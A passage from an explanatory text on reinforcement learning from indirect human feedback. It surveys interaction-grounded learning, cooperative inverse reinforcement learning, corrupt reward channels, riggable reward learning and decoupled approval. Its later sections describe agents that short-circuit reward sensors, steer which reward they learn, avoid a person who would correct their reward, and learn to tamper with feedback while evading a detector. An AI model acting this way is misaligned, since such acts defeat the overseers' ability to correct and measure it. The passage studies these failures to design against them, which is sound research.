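The agent searches for a policy π and a *decoder* ψ, which turns feedback into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. It can't just choose the pair with the highest decoded reward, because a decoder that calls everything good would always win. Instead, the agent maximises the gain over a reference policy that the designer knows to be poor:

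V(π, ψ) − V(π_ref, ψ),

where V(π, ψ) is the average decoded reward under π. A decoder that calls everything good now has a gain of zero.

The method assumes that, once the reward is fixed, the feedback doesn't depend on the context or the action. An owner who is pleased must react in the same way whichever plant the robot was tending and whatever it did. The decoder's mistakes then affect every policy alike, and the gain equals

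(V(π) − V(π_ref)) × Δψ.

Here V(π) is the true average reward, and Δψ is the decoder's average output when r = 1 minus its average output when r = 0. As long as Δψ is positive, the policy with the highest decoded reward also has the highest true reward, even if the decoder is often wrong.

### How good and bad can be swapped

Suppose the houseplant robot is equally likely to meet a dry plant or a wet one in each round. Watering a dry plant or leaving a wet one alone earns a reward of 1, and the opposite choices earn 0. After a right choice, the owner taps the table 90% of the time and hums otherwise. After a wrong choice, she hums 90% of the time and taps otherwise. The robot hears the sounds but doesn't know what they mean.

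The table compares two policies and two decoders. One reference policy picks actions at random, and the other, an old timer, chooses correctly only 20% of the time.

| Policy | Decoder | Decoded reward | Gain over random | Gain over timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Tap is good | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Always right | Hum is good | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.64 |
| Always wrong | Tap is good | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.16 |
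| Always wrong | Hum is good | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

With the random reference policy, a robot that is always right scores the same as one that is always wrong and has swapped the meanings of the sounds. More data can't break the tie, because an owner with the opposite wishes and the opposite habits would make the same sounds. The timer breaks the tie only because the designer knows that the timer is usually wrong. If the timer were right 80% of the time, the same calculation would favour the robot that is always wrong.

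Xie and colleagues therefore add a second assumption,

(V(π*) − V(π_ref)) × Δψ* ≥ V(π_ref) + η,

where π* is the best policy, ψ* is the decoder with the largest Δψ, and η is a positive margin. A random reference policy never satisfies this with two actions. With ten actions, one of them right, random choice earns 0.1, so the correct pair can gain up to 0.9 and a swapped pair at most 0.1.

### Recognising digits without labels

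In the main experiment, the context is a picture of a handwritten digit and the agent guesses which digit it is. A right guess produces a picture of a 1, and a wrong guess produces a picture of a 0. After 60,000 random guesses, the agent learned a policy that was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% for an agent that saw the reward and 90.6% for a program that was given every correct label. The gap between the two agents is smaller than the standard deviation of each agent's accuracy across the 16 runs, which was more than 4 percentage points.

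Sorting the feedback pictures into two groups would also have solved this task, but that doesn't work in general. Xie and colleagues describe ten versions of the task, one for each digit. In the version for 3, a right guess produces a picture of a 3 and a wrong guess produces a picture of any other digit at random. If the agent guesses at random, all ten digits appear equally often in every version, so it can't tell from the pictures alone which digit means success. It has to use how the feedback varies with its contexts and actions.

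For an agent that learns while it acts, the regret bound grows like n^(2/3), the rate for the hard class of partial monitoring problems, and is inversely proportional to Δψ. If the owner tapped after 60% of right choices and 40% of wrong ones, Δψ would fall from 0.8 to 0.2 and the main term of the bound would be four times as large. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, address such hard-to-distinguish feedback by using the independence assumption in training. They seek a decoder for which the feedback carries as little further information as possible about the context and action.

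### When the action affects the feedback

The independence assumption fails if the feedback contains information about the action. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) consider a device that shows a person a number and uses a brain scan to tell whether it is the number they had in mind. The scan reflects both the person's judgement and their perception of the number on the screen, which is the device's action.

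The original method can fail badly, as an example adapted from theirs shows. Suppose the agent guesses digits that are all equally common. The feedback is the guess itself if it is wrong and the next digit up if it is right, with 0 following 9. An agent that is always right sees every digit equally often, as a random guesser does, so its gain is zero with any decoder. An agent that always guesses 1 sees a 1 in 90% of rounds, while a random guesser sees a 1 in 10%. With the decoder "1 is good", its gain is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The original method ranks this agent above the one that is always right, even though it is right only 10% of the time.

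The 2022 method lets the feedback depend on both the action and the reward, but not on anything else about the context. Among the rounds in which the agent guessed 7, any relationship between the picture and the feedback must then come from the reward. For each action, the method fits a function f that predicts the reward from the context and a decoder ψ that estimates it from the feedback. It chooses the pair with the largest covariance, which equals

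ρ(1 − ρ)(f₁ − f₀)(ψ₁ − ψ₀).

Here ρ is the share of those rounds that have a reward of 1, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark averages over rounds with that reward. If an action is equally good in every context, f₁ and f₀ are equal and the method can't learn a decoder for it.

Reversing both f and ψ leaves the covariance unchanged, so good and bad can now be swapped separately for each action. With ten actions there are 1,024 combinations, and only one is right. To choose among them, the designer has to know, for each action, whether some reference policy is usually right or wrong when it takes that action. If random guesses of 7 are usually wrong but the decoder labels most of them good, the method reverses the decoder for that action.

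The next table gives the accuracy of both methods. In the data sets, the feedback was two numbers, the action and the reward, and the agent had no information about what they meant. The brain scans came from a simulator based on real recordings, and the agent chose between three numbers.

| Test | Original method | 2022 method | Reward shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 data sets | 15.7% | 35.7% | 58.0% |
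| The 83 largest data sets | 11.9% | 50.1% | 58.4% |
| Simulated scans, 1% noise | 32.6% | 89.1% | – |
| Simulated scans, 10% noise | 33.3% | 64.3% | – |

Always giving the same answer would have been right 25.3% of the time on the 271 data sets, so the original method did worse than ignoring the context. The new method needs much more data, which is why it did better on the large sets. Its error bound scales with √(K³/n), so doubling the number of actions, K, requires about eight times as many examples, n, to keep the same bound.

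### Feedback that differs between people

One owner may hum when she is pleased and another when she is annoyed, so the same feedback can indicate different rewards. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lets the feedback depend on both the reward and the context, which can include the user's identity. It assumes that once the context and reward are fixed, the feedback does not depend on the action. Maghakian and colleagues had tested a method for this setting in 2022 without proving that it works. Zhang and colleagues proved the first regret bound, of order n^(2/3).

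The agent first acts at random and learns to predict its own action from the context and the feedback. Suppose one of ten actions is right. Feedback for the right action identifies it with certainty, while feedback for a wrong action leaves nine equally likely possibilities. So if the feedback makes the agent's action easy to predict, the reward was probably 1.

This works because right actions are rarer than wrong ones. The method requires the expected rewards of all K actions to add up to less than K/2 in every context, and the best action to have a high enough expected reward. If there are two actions and one is right, the sum is exactly K/2. Both kinds of feedback then identify the action equally well, so the agent again can't tell good from bad.

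In a test with handwritten digits, a right guess produced a picture of the next digit and a wrong guess produced a picture of the previous one. A picture of a 5 therefore meant the guess was right if the original digit was 4 and wrong if it was 6. The best version of the method correctly identified 90.3% of new digits.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model to choose between five answers to a question, using only a user's written reply to the answer it chose. A large language model wrote the good answer and a much smaller model wrote the four bad ones. The average true reward rose during training. But the large model also simulated the users, writing their replies with instructions to sound satisfied or dissatisfied. Real users may be harder to interpret.

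### Feedback at the end of a sequence

An assistant that books a restaurant may ask several questions before the user reacts. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2024 method to tasks like this. The hidden reward is either 0 or 1 and comes at the last step, followed by the feedback.

The agent first has to reach each possible final state often enough to learn what feedback means there. It learns a separate policy for reaching each one, using a substitute reward of 1 for arriving, much as directed exploration does. It ignores states it can rarely reach, since they hardly affect the average reward. In each remaining state, it tries actions at random and learns a decoder.

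Some final states are dead ends where every action has the same expected reward, c. The feedback there gives no information about the action, so the agent can't infer c and the designer has to supply it. For example, if the best alternative earns 0.7, the agent should avoid the dead end when c = 0 and head for it when c = 0.9.

The regret bound is of order T^(3/4) for T episodes. Ignoring constants, this is about 31,600 for a million episodes, compared with 10,000 for the single-step method. In a three-step simulation, the average reward reached about 0.70, and the best possible was 0.729. In two-turn dialogues about booking restaurants and films, it reached 0.95 out of 1, although a language model had written the wrong options. Zhang and colleagues also mention a 2025 result by Xu and colleagues for natural-language feedback, which assumes that the learner has a reliable way to verify the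 signal.

### Messages with a known meaning

An agent that already knows which words express approval can learn from ordinary language without mistaking approval for disapproval. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses software to rate how positive a message is, then works out what the message refers to. "Good job" refers to what the learner just did, "you should have gone left" to an action it could have taken, and "yellow is bad" to a feature. The method then finds the feature values that best explain the ratings.

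For example, suppose a robot collects two pink squares and one yellow circle, and "good job" gets a rating of +10. If "yellow is bad" then gets −16, the best fit is −16 for yellow and +13 for each pink square, because 2 × 13 − 16 = 10. This calculation ignores noise and the agent's prior.

Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs play a game in which only the teacher could see what objects were worth. Teachers gave praise or criticism in 63% of episodes, described features in 34%, and said what the learner should have done in only 6%. At first they mostly described features, then moved to praise as the learner improved. A program that used only praise and criticism would have missed much of the early teaching. When people taught the method directly, a version with extra assumptions about what teachers leave unsaid came close to human performance.

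### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

People's actions also give information about the reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that the person acts more or less optimally. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the task as a game between a person and a robot. Both try to maximise the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot sees the person's actions but no rewards.

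If the robot knows how the person would act for each value of θ, it faces an ordinary POMDP in which θ is a hidden part of the state and the person's actions are observations. It can then update its beliefs about θ each time the person acts, as the houseplant robot did when the owner frowned.

A person who knows that the robot is watching may act differently to teach it, so the two policies have to be chosen together. Problems with several decision-makers who know different things are generally very hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify this one by imagining a coordinator who knows only what the robot knows. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, which the person then applies to the true θ. The coordinator therefore faces a single-agent POMDP, and its solution gives the best pair of policies. The person's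 best action depends only on the state of the world, the robot's current beliefs and θ. The calculation is still large, because with three actions and ten values of θ there are 59,049 possible rules at each step.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.53. If the person makes two paperclips, the robot infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, for a total of 92 × 0.53, or about 48.8. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. She should therefore make one of each, even though two paperclips would be worth slightly more if she were working alone. A robot that assumed she was making the most valuable items would misinterpret that choice.

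### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Even perfect behaviour usually fits many reward functions. In the original houseplant task, a robot watching a perfect gardener who waters regularly can infer that w, the reward for neglecting a dry plant, is below the earlier limit of about 0.53. It cannot tell whether w is 0 or 0.3.

The difference could matter in another task. If watering a dry plant earned only 0.2 and γ were still 0.9, regular watering would return about 1.05, and never watering would return 10w. The robot should then water if w = 0 but not if w = 0.3. Copying the gardener's policy is safe in the original task, but the robot needs to know w to adapt to the new one.

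### Watching someone who is still learning

The agent being observed may still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a predictor that watches such a learner. The learner sees its own rewards and improves with practice, while the predictor sees only the learner's states and actions. What the predictor can infer depends on how the learner behaves.

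They first assume only that the learner's average regret per step shrinks to zero. The predictor can then find good actions by treating the learner's most recent action in the same situation as the best one. In a task without states and with rewards between 0 and 1, the predictor's total regret is at most 1 more than the learner's. But it can't generally recover the rewards. A learner that always takes the first action has no regret if that action earns 1 and the others earn 0, or if all the actions earn the same. Its behaviour is identical in both cases, so watching it for longer wouldn't reduce the predictor's error.

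The second model is a *Boltzmann* learner, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βR̂), where R̂ is its current estimate of the action's reward and β measures how strongly it favours actions with higher estimates. This learner keeps making mistakes, and their frequency shows how much the rewards differ. If it eventually chooses one action 73.1% of the time and another 26.9%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 1, so their rewards differ by 1 if β = 1 and by 0.5 if β = 2. The predictor therefore has to know β. It also has to fix the sum of the rewards, because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the learner's choices.

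Suppose β = 1 and the learner chose evenly between the two actions for its first 200 steps. A predictor that counts all the choices would estimate a reward difference of about 0.78 after 1,000 steps and 0.98 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging works if the learner's own estimates improve fast enough. The error bound is larger when some actions are rare, so a learner that almost never makes mistakes provides little information about the alternatives. They acknowledge that the model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, since a perfect Boltzmann learner would have to estimate its rewards perfectly.

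### What a signal must satisfy

Before using any of these signals in place of the reward, the designer must state how likely each signal is under each possible reward function. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, do this separately for demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, then combine the evidence by Bayes' rule. In their tests, combining several types of feedback worked better than using one. The table lists what the designer must supply for each signal and what the signal can leave undetermined.

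| Signal | What the designer has to supply | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture or sound | What it depends on besides the reward, and a way to tell good from bad | Rewards in situations where every action gets the same reaction |
| Demonstration | How often the person makes mistakes | Rewards away from the demonstrated behaviour |
| Comparison | How reliably the person picks the better option | Trade-offs that the compared options don't involve |
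| Rating | Where one score ends and the next begins | Differences between behaviours with the same score |
| Stop | How much bad behaviour the person tolerates | What the agent should have done instead |

These descriptions must also hold for the behaviour the policy will produce. For example, a model of comparisons that assumes the person saw all of the behaviour will lead to wrong inferences about the reward when the person saw only part of it.

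How the agent models the person matters even when the person does nothing. In Baur and colleagues' model of stops, a person becomes more likely to step in as the agent's mistakes accumulate. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that it is behaving perfectly or losing 1 unit of reward at every step, and its owner lets it continue for two steps. If past mistakes count in full, a strict owner might have only a 22% chance of staying silent through two bad steps, while a patient one might have a 74% chance. Her silence therefore raises the probability of perfect behaviour to 82% if she is strict, but only to 57% if she is patient. A robot that mistakes a patient owner for a strict one will be too confident that it is behaving perfectly.

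## Keeping the policy from distorting the evidence about its reward

The guarantees for monitored MDPs assume that the monitor never shows a false reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what can happen without that assumption. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. A reward model trained on this sensor would rate the shower highly, and a policy trained on the model would keep going back. More data wouldn't correct this error, because every visit to the shower would seem to confirm it.

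### Rewards that are false in some states

A *corrupt reward MDP* is an MDP with a corruption function C, which turns the true reward of a state s into the reward the agent observes there:

observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s)).

C returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward in any uncorrupted state. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and regret counts only true rewards. The agent observes a reward in every state, with no indication of which are false.

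Everitt and colleagues prove a *no-free-lunch theorem* for this setting. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The table gives an example with two rooms.

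| Room | Observed reward | True reward in environment A | True reward in environment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In A, the shower breaks the sensor. In B, the shower really is that good and the sensor is slightly wrong in the kitchen. A robot that spends a share x of its time in the kitchen loses 0.6(1 − x) per step in A and 0.6x in B. If it always stays in one room, it loses 0.6 per step in the worse case. Splitting its time equally minimizes the worst-case loss, at 0.3 per step in both A and B, so by this measure no amount of reasoning can do better than choosing the room by coin toss.

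### A Bayesian agent that maximises true reward

An agent can still do badly if it treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward and maximises its estimate of the true reward. Such an agent would avoid the shower if it thought the sensor was broken there. Everitt and colleagues analyse it under favourable assumptions: some states are known to be safe, at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. They still find tasks in which its average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states.

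Suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent knows that at most two are corrupt. It concludes that the state showing 1 is probably the best, so it goes there and stays. If that state is really worth 0.1, and the state showing 0.1 is really worth 1, the agent loses 0.9 per step forever. Revisiting states doesn't help, because each state always shows the same number. A more suspicious agent might prefer the state showing 0.9, but it would fail in the same way if that state were corrupt.

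This is a worst-case result. The agent's policy is by definition the best available on average across the environments it considers possible, weighted by its prior. But experience can't correct that prior, as is also the case when an agent can never observe its rewards.

Choosing less greedily can reduce the damage. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, then stays in the one it picked. Everitt and colleagues set the threshold at 1 − √(q/|S|), where |S| is the number of states. In the example, this is about 0.55, so the agent chooses among the five states with observed rewards from 0.6 to 1. Their true rewards average 0.62, compared with 0.1 for the Bayesian agent. In a test on a grid of 25 cells, one of them corrupt, ordinary Q-learning averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.01 in true reward. Quantilising agents averaged between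 0.67 and 0.77 in true reward, though results varied widely between runs. The method depends on good states being much more common than corrupt ones.

### Reports about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can observe a state's reward only by being in that state, so if the sensor reads too high there, the agent has no other evidence that would reveal the error. With *decoupled feedback*, as Everitt and colleagues define it, the agent in state s receives a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state s′. The report is blank if s′ is not observable from s.

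They represent this with an *observation graph*, which has an arrow from s to s′ if the agent can get a report about s′ while in s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's only arrow leads back to itself. With decoupled feedback, arrows from several states can lead to the shower, so the robot can compare the reports about the shower that it gets in the kitchen, in the hall and in the shower itself. The corruption depends on where the robot is when it gets a report, whichever state the report is about.

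The smallest example has two states, the kitchen and the shower, each with a reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt. Suppose the robot hears in both states that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1.

| Feedback | Reports received in the kitchen | Reports received in the shower | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |
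| Ordinary | Kitchen 0 | Shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the robot can rule out any other pair of true rewards, because it would mean that both states are corrupt, and the robot knows that at least one is not. With ordinary feedback, the robot can rule out only (1, 0), because either number could be the false one.

The example works because the reports agree. If the robot were told in the kitchen that the shower was worth 0, and in the shower that it was worth 1, it couldn't tell which state was corrupt. A report about the shower from a third state would let the robot decide by majority vote.

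The general theorem guarantees that the agent can settle every such disagreement. It has four conditions:

- The possible environments form a countable set, and there is a limit, D, on the average time the agent needs to get from any state to any other in any of them.
- Every report the agent receives in a safe state is either true or blank.
- At most q of the remaining states ever produce false reports.
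- For every state s′, the agent can receive reports about s′ in at least one safe state or in more than 2q states.

Under these conditions, some policy learns the entire true reward function in a finite expected number of steps. The average regret per step of the Bayesian agent from the earlier example also shrinks to zero. With q = 2, for instance, five states must give reports about the shower, so that at least three of the reports are true. With q = 1, the two-state example meets the last condition only if one of the states is known to be safe, since two is not more than 2q.

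The theorem shows that learning is possible, but the policy in its proof is far too slow to use, because it explores by walking at random. The bound on the expected number of steps is 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³. With 25 states, four actions and D = 10, the bound is about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps.

Whether the conditions hold depends on the source of the feedback. Everitt and colleagues think the conditions are realistic for an agent that learns values from stories, because it can be in many different places and still hear a story about almost any state. The conditions are also realistic if a supervisor evaluates situations carefully while the agent is back in a secure laboratory. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case, since a person's actions mostly give information about the states that person can soon reach.

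In one of their examples, a robot can learn what a person prefers only by watching her in one room, where she appears to be trying to stay. She may prefer that room, or she may be trying to leave while the robot systematically misperceives her actions there. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the robot considers misperception less likely, it will stay in that room, and if she was trying to leave, it will never correct its mistake.

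The assumption about corruption suits faulty sensors best. If a supervisor makes the same mistake about the shower wherever the robot asks, the reports will agree with each other but be false.

### Corrupt rewards that stand out from their neighbours

An agent without reports about other states may still be able to detect corruption if it knows that similar states have similar rewards. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the designer can supply a distance between states such that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than that distance. They call corruption *spiky* if the observed rewards break this limit more between any corrupt state and the sound states than between any sound state and all states. At least one state must be sound.

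The algorithm ranks the states by how much they break the limit, then marks them as corrupt one at a time until the remaining states no longer break it. Suppose five cells in a row have true rewards of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the distance between two cells is the number of steps between them. The leftmost cell is corrupt and shows 11. Its reward differs from the next cell's by 4 at a distance of 1, and from the third cell's by 3 at a distance of 2, so it breaks the limit twice. Those two cells break it once each, and the others not at all. The algorithm marks the leftmost cell as corrupt, which leaves no violations.

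The sound cells also limit the corrupt cell's possible reward. The nearest one is worth 7 and is one step away, so the corrupt cell's true reward must be between 6 and 8. The agent uses the lower limit, 6, which happens to be the true reward in this example. Mancuso and colleagues prove that this leads to an optimal policy if at least one optimal policy avoids all corrupt states.

On each of two 5 × 5 grids, an agent that trusted the observed rewards had an average true reward of 48, compared with 64 for an agent that saw the true rewards. With the detection algorithm, an agent that saw only the corrupt rewards also reached 64, though it needed 1.8 times as many episodes in one grid and 2.1 times as many in the other. In the second grid, the optimal path passed through corrupt cells, so the method can work in cases its guarantee doesn't cover.

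The result depends on the distance measure the designer chooses. If rewards rose gradually towards a corrupt cell, the algorithm would not detect the corruption. If a real treasure lay in an otherwise worthless area, the true rewards would violate the assumption, and the algorithm might discard the treasure as corrupt.

### When the agent chooses whom to ask

In a corrupt reward MDP, the true reward is fixed and only the observations of it can be false. But when an agent learns its reward from people while it acts, its actions can help determine which reward it ends up with.

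Armstrong (2017), in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, describes any process for learning a reward by its final conclusions. For each complete history h of actions and observations, the process gives a probability P(R | h) to each candidate reward function R. The history might contain answers to questions, demonstrations or anything else. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = E[Σ P(R | h) R(h)],

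where the sum runs over the candidate reward functions, R(h) is the total reward that R assigns to the history, and the average is over the histories that π produces. The history appears twice in this formula. It determines how much reward the agent earns, and it also determines which reward function does the scoring. An agent can therefore raise V by steering its own learning towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

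*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Succeeding as a banker is easier, so the child expects a score of 10 with the banker reward and 1 with the doctor reward. Asking the mother also lowers the score by 1, whichever reward is correct.

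| Parent asked | Score under the banker reward | Score under the doctor reward | Reward learned | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the mother is worse by 1 under both candidate rewards, so a child who cared about either career, or any fixed mixture of the two, would ask the father. This child still asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1.

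### Riggable and influenceable learning

The child's learning process is *riggable*, meaning the policy can change the expected reward function (the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their final probabilities). A process is *unriggable* if the policy can't change this average, whatever has happened so far.

Armstrong and colleagues also define a stricter property. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the agent reaches its conclusions by estimating this with Bayes' rule. For example, suppose the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favour. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that was already settled.

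Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child then has a 50% chance of learning each reward whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines which reward it learns, so the process is influenceable.

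An unriggable process can still have very bad results. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward is normally 1 if its side wins and 0 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two rewards, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent wins only 20% of its games and can lose whenever it tries, swapping the rewards and then losing on purpose raises its expected score from 0.2 to 1.

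Unriggability does rule out the child's mistake. Armstrong and colleagues prove that with an unriggable process, an optimal policy never accepts a sure loss under every candidate reward. They also prove that for any riggable process, changing which reward functions its conclusions refer to, without changing its structure, can make the optimal policy accept such a loss.

### Learning what the agent would have been told

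Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy in advance. The agent must then maximise the reward function that the process would have learned under that policy, regardless of what the agent actually does.

Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now. It could write a convenient reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, anything it writes there is not evidence about that reward.

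They tested this on a small grid. The agent can collect money, worth 10 under the banker reward, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward, and it loses 0.1 at every step. The father is nearer than the mother. Until the agent asks one of them, its reward is an equal mixture of the banker and doctor rewards. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the correct reward. The table gives the expected scores of the policies that Q-learning found.

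| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Score by its own learned reward | Score by the correct reward | Correct score with the counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is equally likely, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
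| They agree, but either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but wastes four steps hearing her say it, because only a history that contains her answer gives it the banker reward. In the second row, it avoids both parents because it knows that either answer would leave it with the reward that is harder to earn.

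The counterfactual method has drawbacks. In the third row, the agent has to make the longer trip to the mother, because the father's opinion no longer counts. The designer also has to choose a good default policy. If the default were to ask nobody, the reward would stay an equal mixture of banker and doctor whatever either parent said. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designer of an uninfluenceable process therefore has to settle a great deal beforehand, including exactly what counts as asking a parent.

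### Tracing the paths from action to reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal diagrams to look for designs that let people correct the reward without giving the agent a reason to interfere. In these diagrams, an arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. An ordinary agent with a reward function that people can update has two kinds of path:

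action → environment → reward

action → reward function → reward

The designer wants the agent to earn reward by changing the environment, but the second path means it may also gain by changing the reward function. One remedy is for the agent to evaluate all its plans with the reward function it has now. A later change to the reward function then has no direct effect on the score of a plan, but it can still affect the score indirectly:

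action → later reward function → later action → environment → reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should collect diamonds but starts with a reward for collecting rocks. A person corrects the reward if the robot passes by. If the robot takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the person and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its present reward would continue to guide it, it has no reason to avoid her and ends up collecting diamonds. But such a robot also has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidents.

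Another remedy is to make the reward depend directly on what the person intends and treat her feedback only as evidence of that, as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does. The feedback can then affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, so the agent gains from influencing the feedback only if doing so makes it more informative. This assumes that the feedback has no other effect on the environment and carries information only about the intended reward.

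Removing the incentive to distort feedback doesn't make the feedback accurate. The robot that misperceived a person in one room reached the wrong conclusion even though it had no incentive to misread her.

### Judging one action while taking another

An agent that treats feedback as evidence needs good estimates of its own uncertainty, which are hard to get from neural networks. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead makes a small change to ordinary training methods. As in TAMER, a person gives the agent *approval*, a score for an action's long-term value. The agent therefore only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step and can use a discount factor of 0.

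With *decoupled approval*, the agent does the following at each step:

1. It draws an action a from its policy and takes it.
2. It independently draws a second action k from the same policy and asks the person to rate k.
3. It receives a rating of k, which the effects of a may have corrupted.
4. It changes its policy to make k more likely if the rating is high and less likely if it is low.

In the original version of decoupled feedback, the agent received reports about randomly chosen states. Here, the feedback is about the agent's current state but not necessarily the action it took.

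Suppose the houseplant robot can either water a dry plant or tamper with its feedback. The person's approval is 1 for watering and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to the rating the robot receives at that step. The robot currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action the person rates | Average observed rating, same action taken | Average observed rating, action drawn independently |
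|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 |

If the person always rates the action the robot took, tampering appears better by 9, so training makes it more common. If the action to be rated is drawn independently of the action taken, the extra 10 is equally likely to accompany a rating of watering or of tampering. Watering then appears better by 1, the true difference in approval.

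The general proof uses the *policy gradient*, the direction in which training adjusts the policy's parameters θ. Let δ(s, k) be the person's true approval of k in state s, and let c be the amount that tampering adds. The expected update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)],

where ∇ means the rate of change with respect to θ. The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k. Its second factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all the actions must keep adding up to 1. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering. Individual updates can still be much noisier, since the extra 10 arrives in some steps and not in others.

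Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning in this way. They prove that the differences between its Q entries converge to the true differences in approval, provided the method corrects for some actions being rated more often than others.

### What the tampering experiments measured

Uesato and colleagues tested these methods in a simulated room where the agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could alter it by moving the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

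| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
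| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval. An agent that considers only the present step has no reason to look for a chance to tamper, though it may take one it comes across. Decoupling reduced tampering further. The best result matched the tampering rate of an agent with secure rewards, which couldn't gain anything by moving the blocks. Each figure averages only two training runs, but for the approval methods the rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs.

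The detector's results show why relying on penalties alone is risky. The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had trained without it. But an agent that trained against it eventually learned to tamper without setting it off, and did so in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't require the person to recognise tampering, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid accidental tampering.

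### Where decoupled approval can fail

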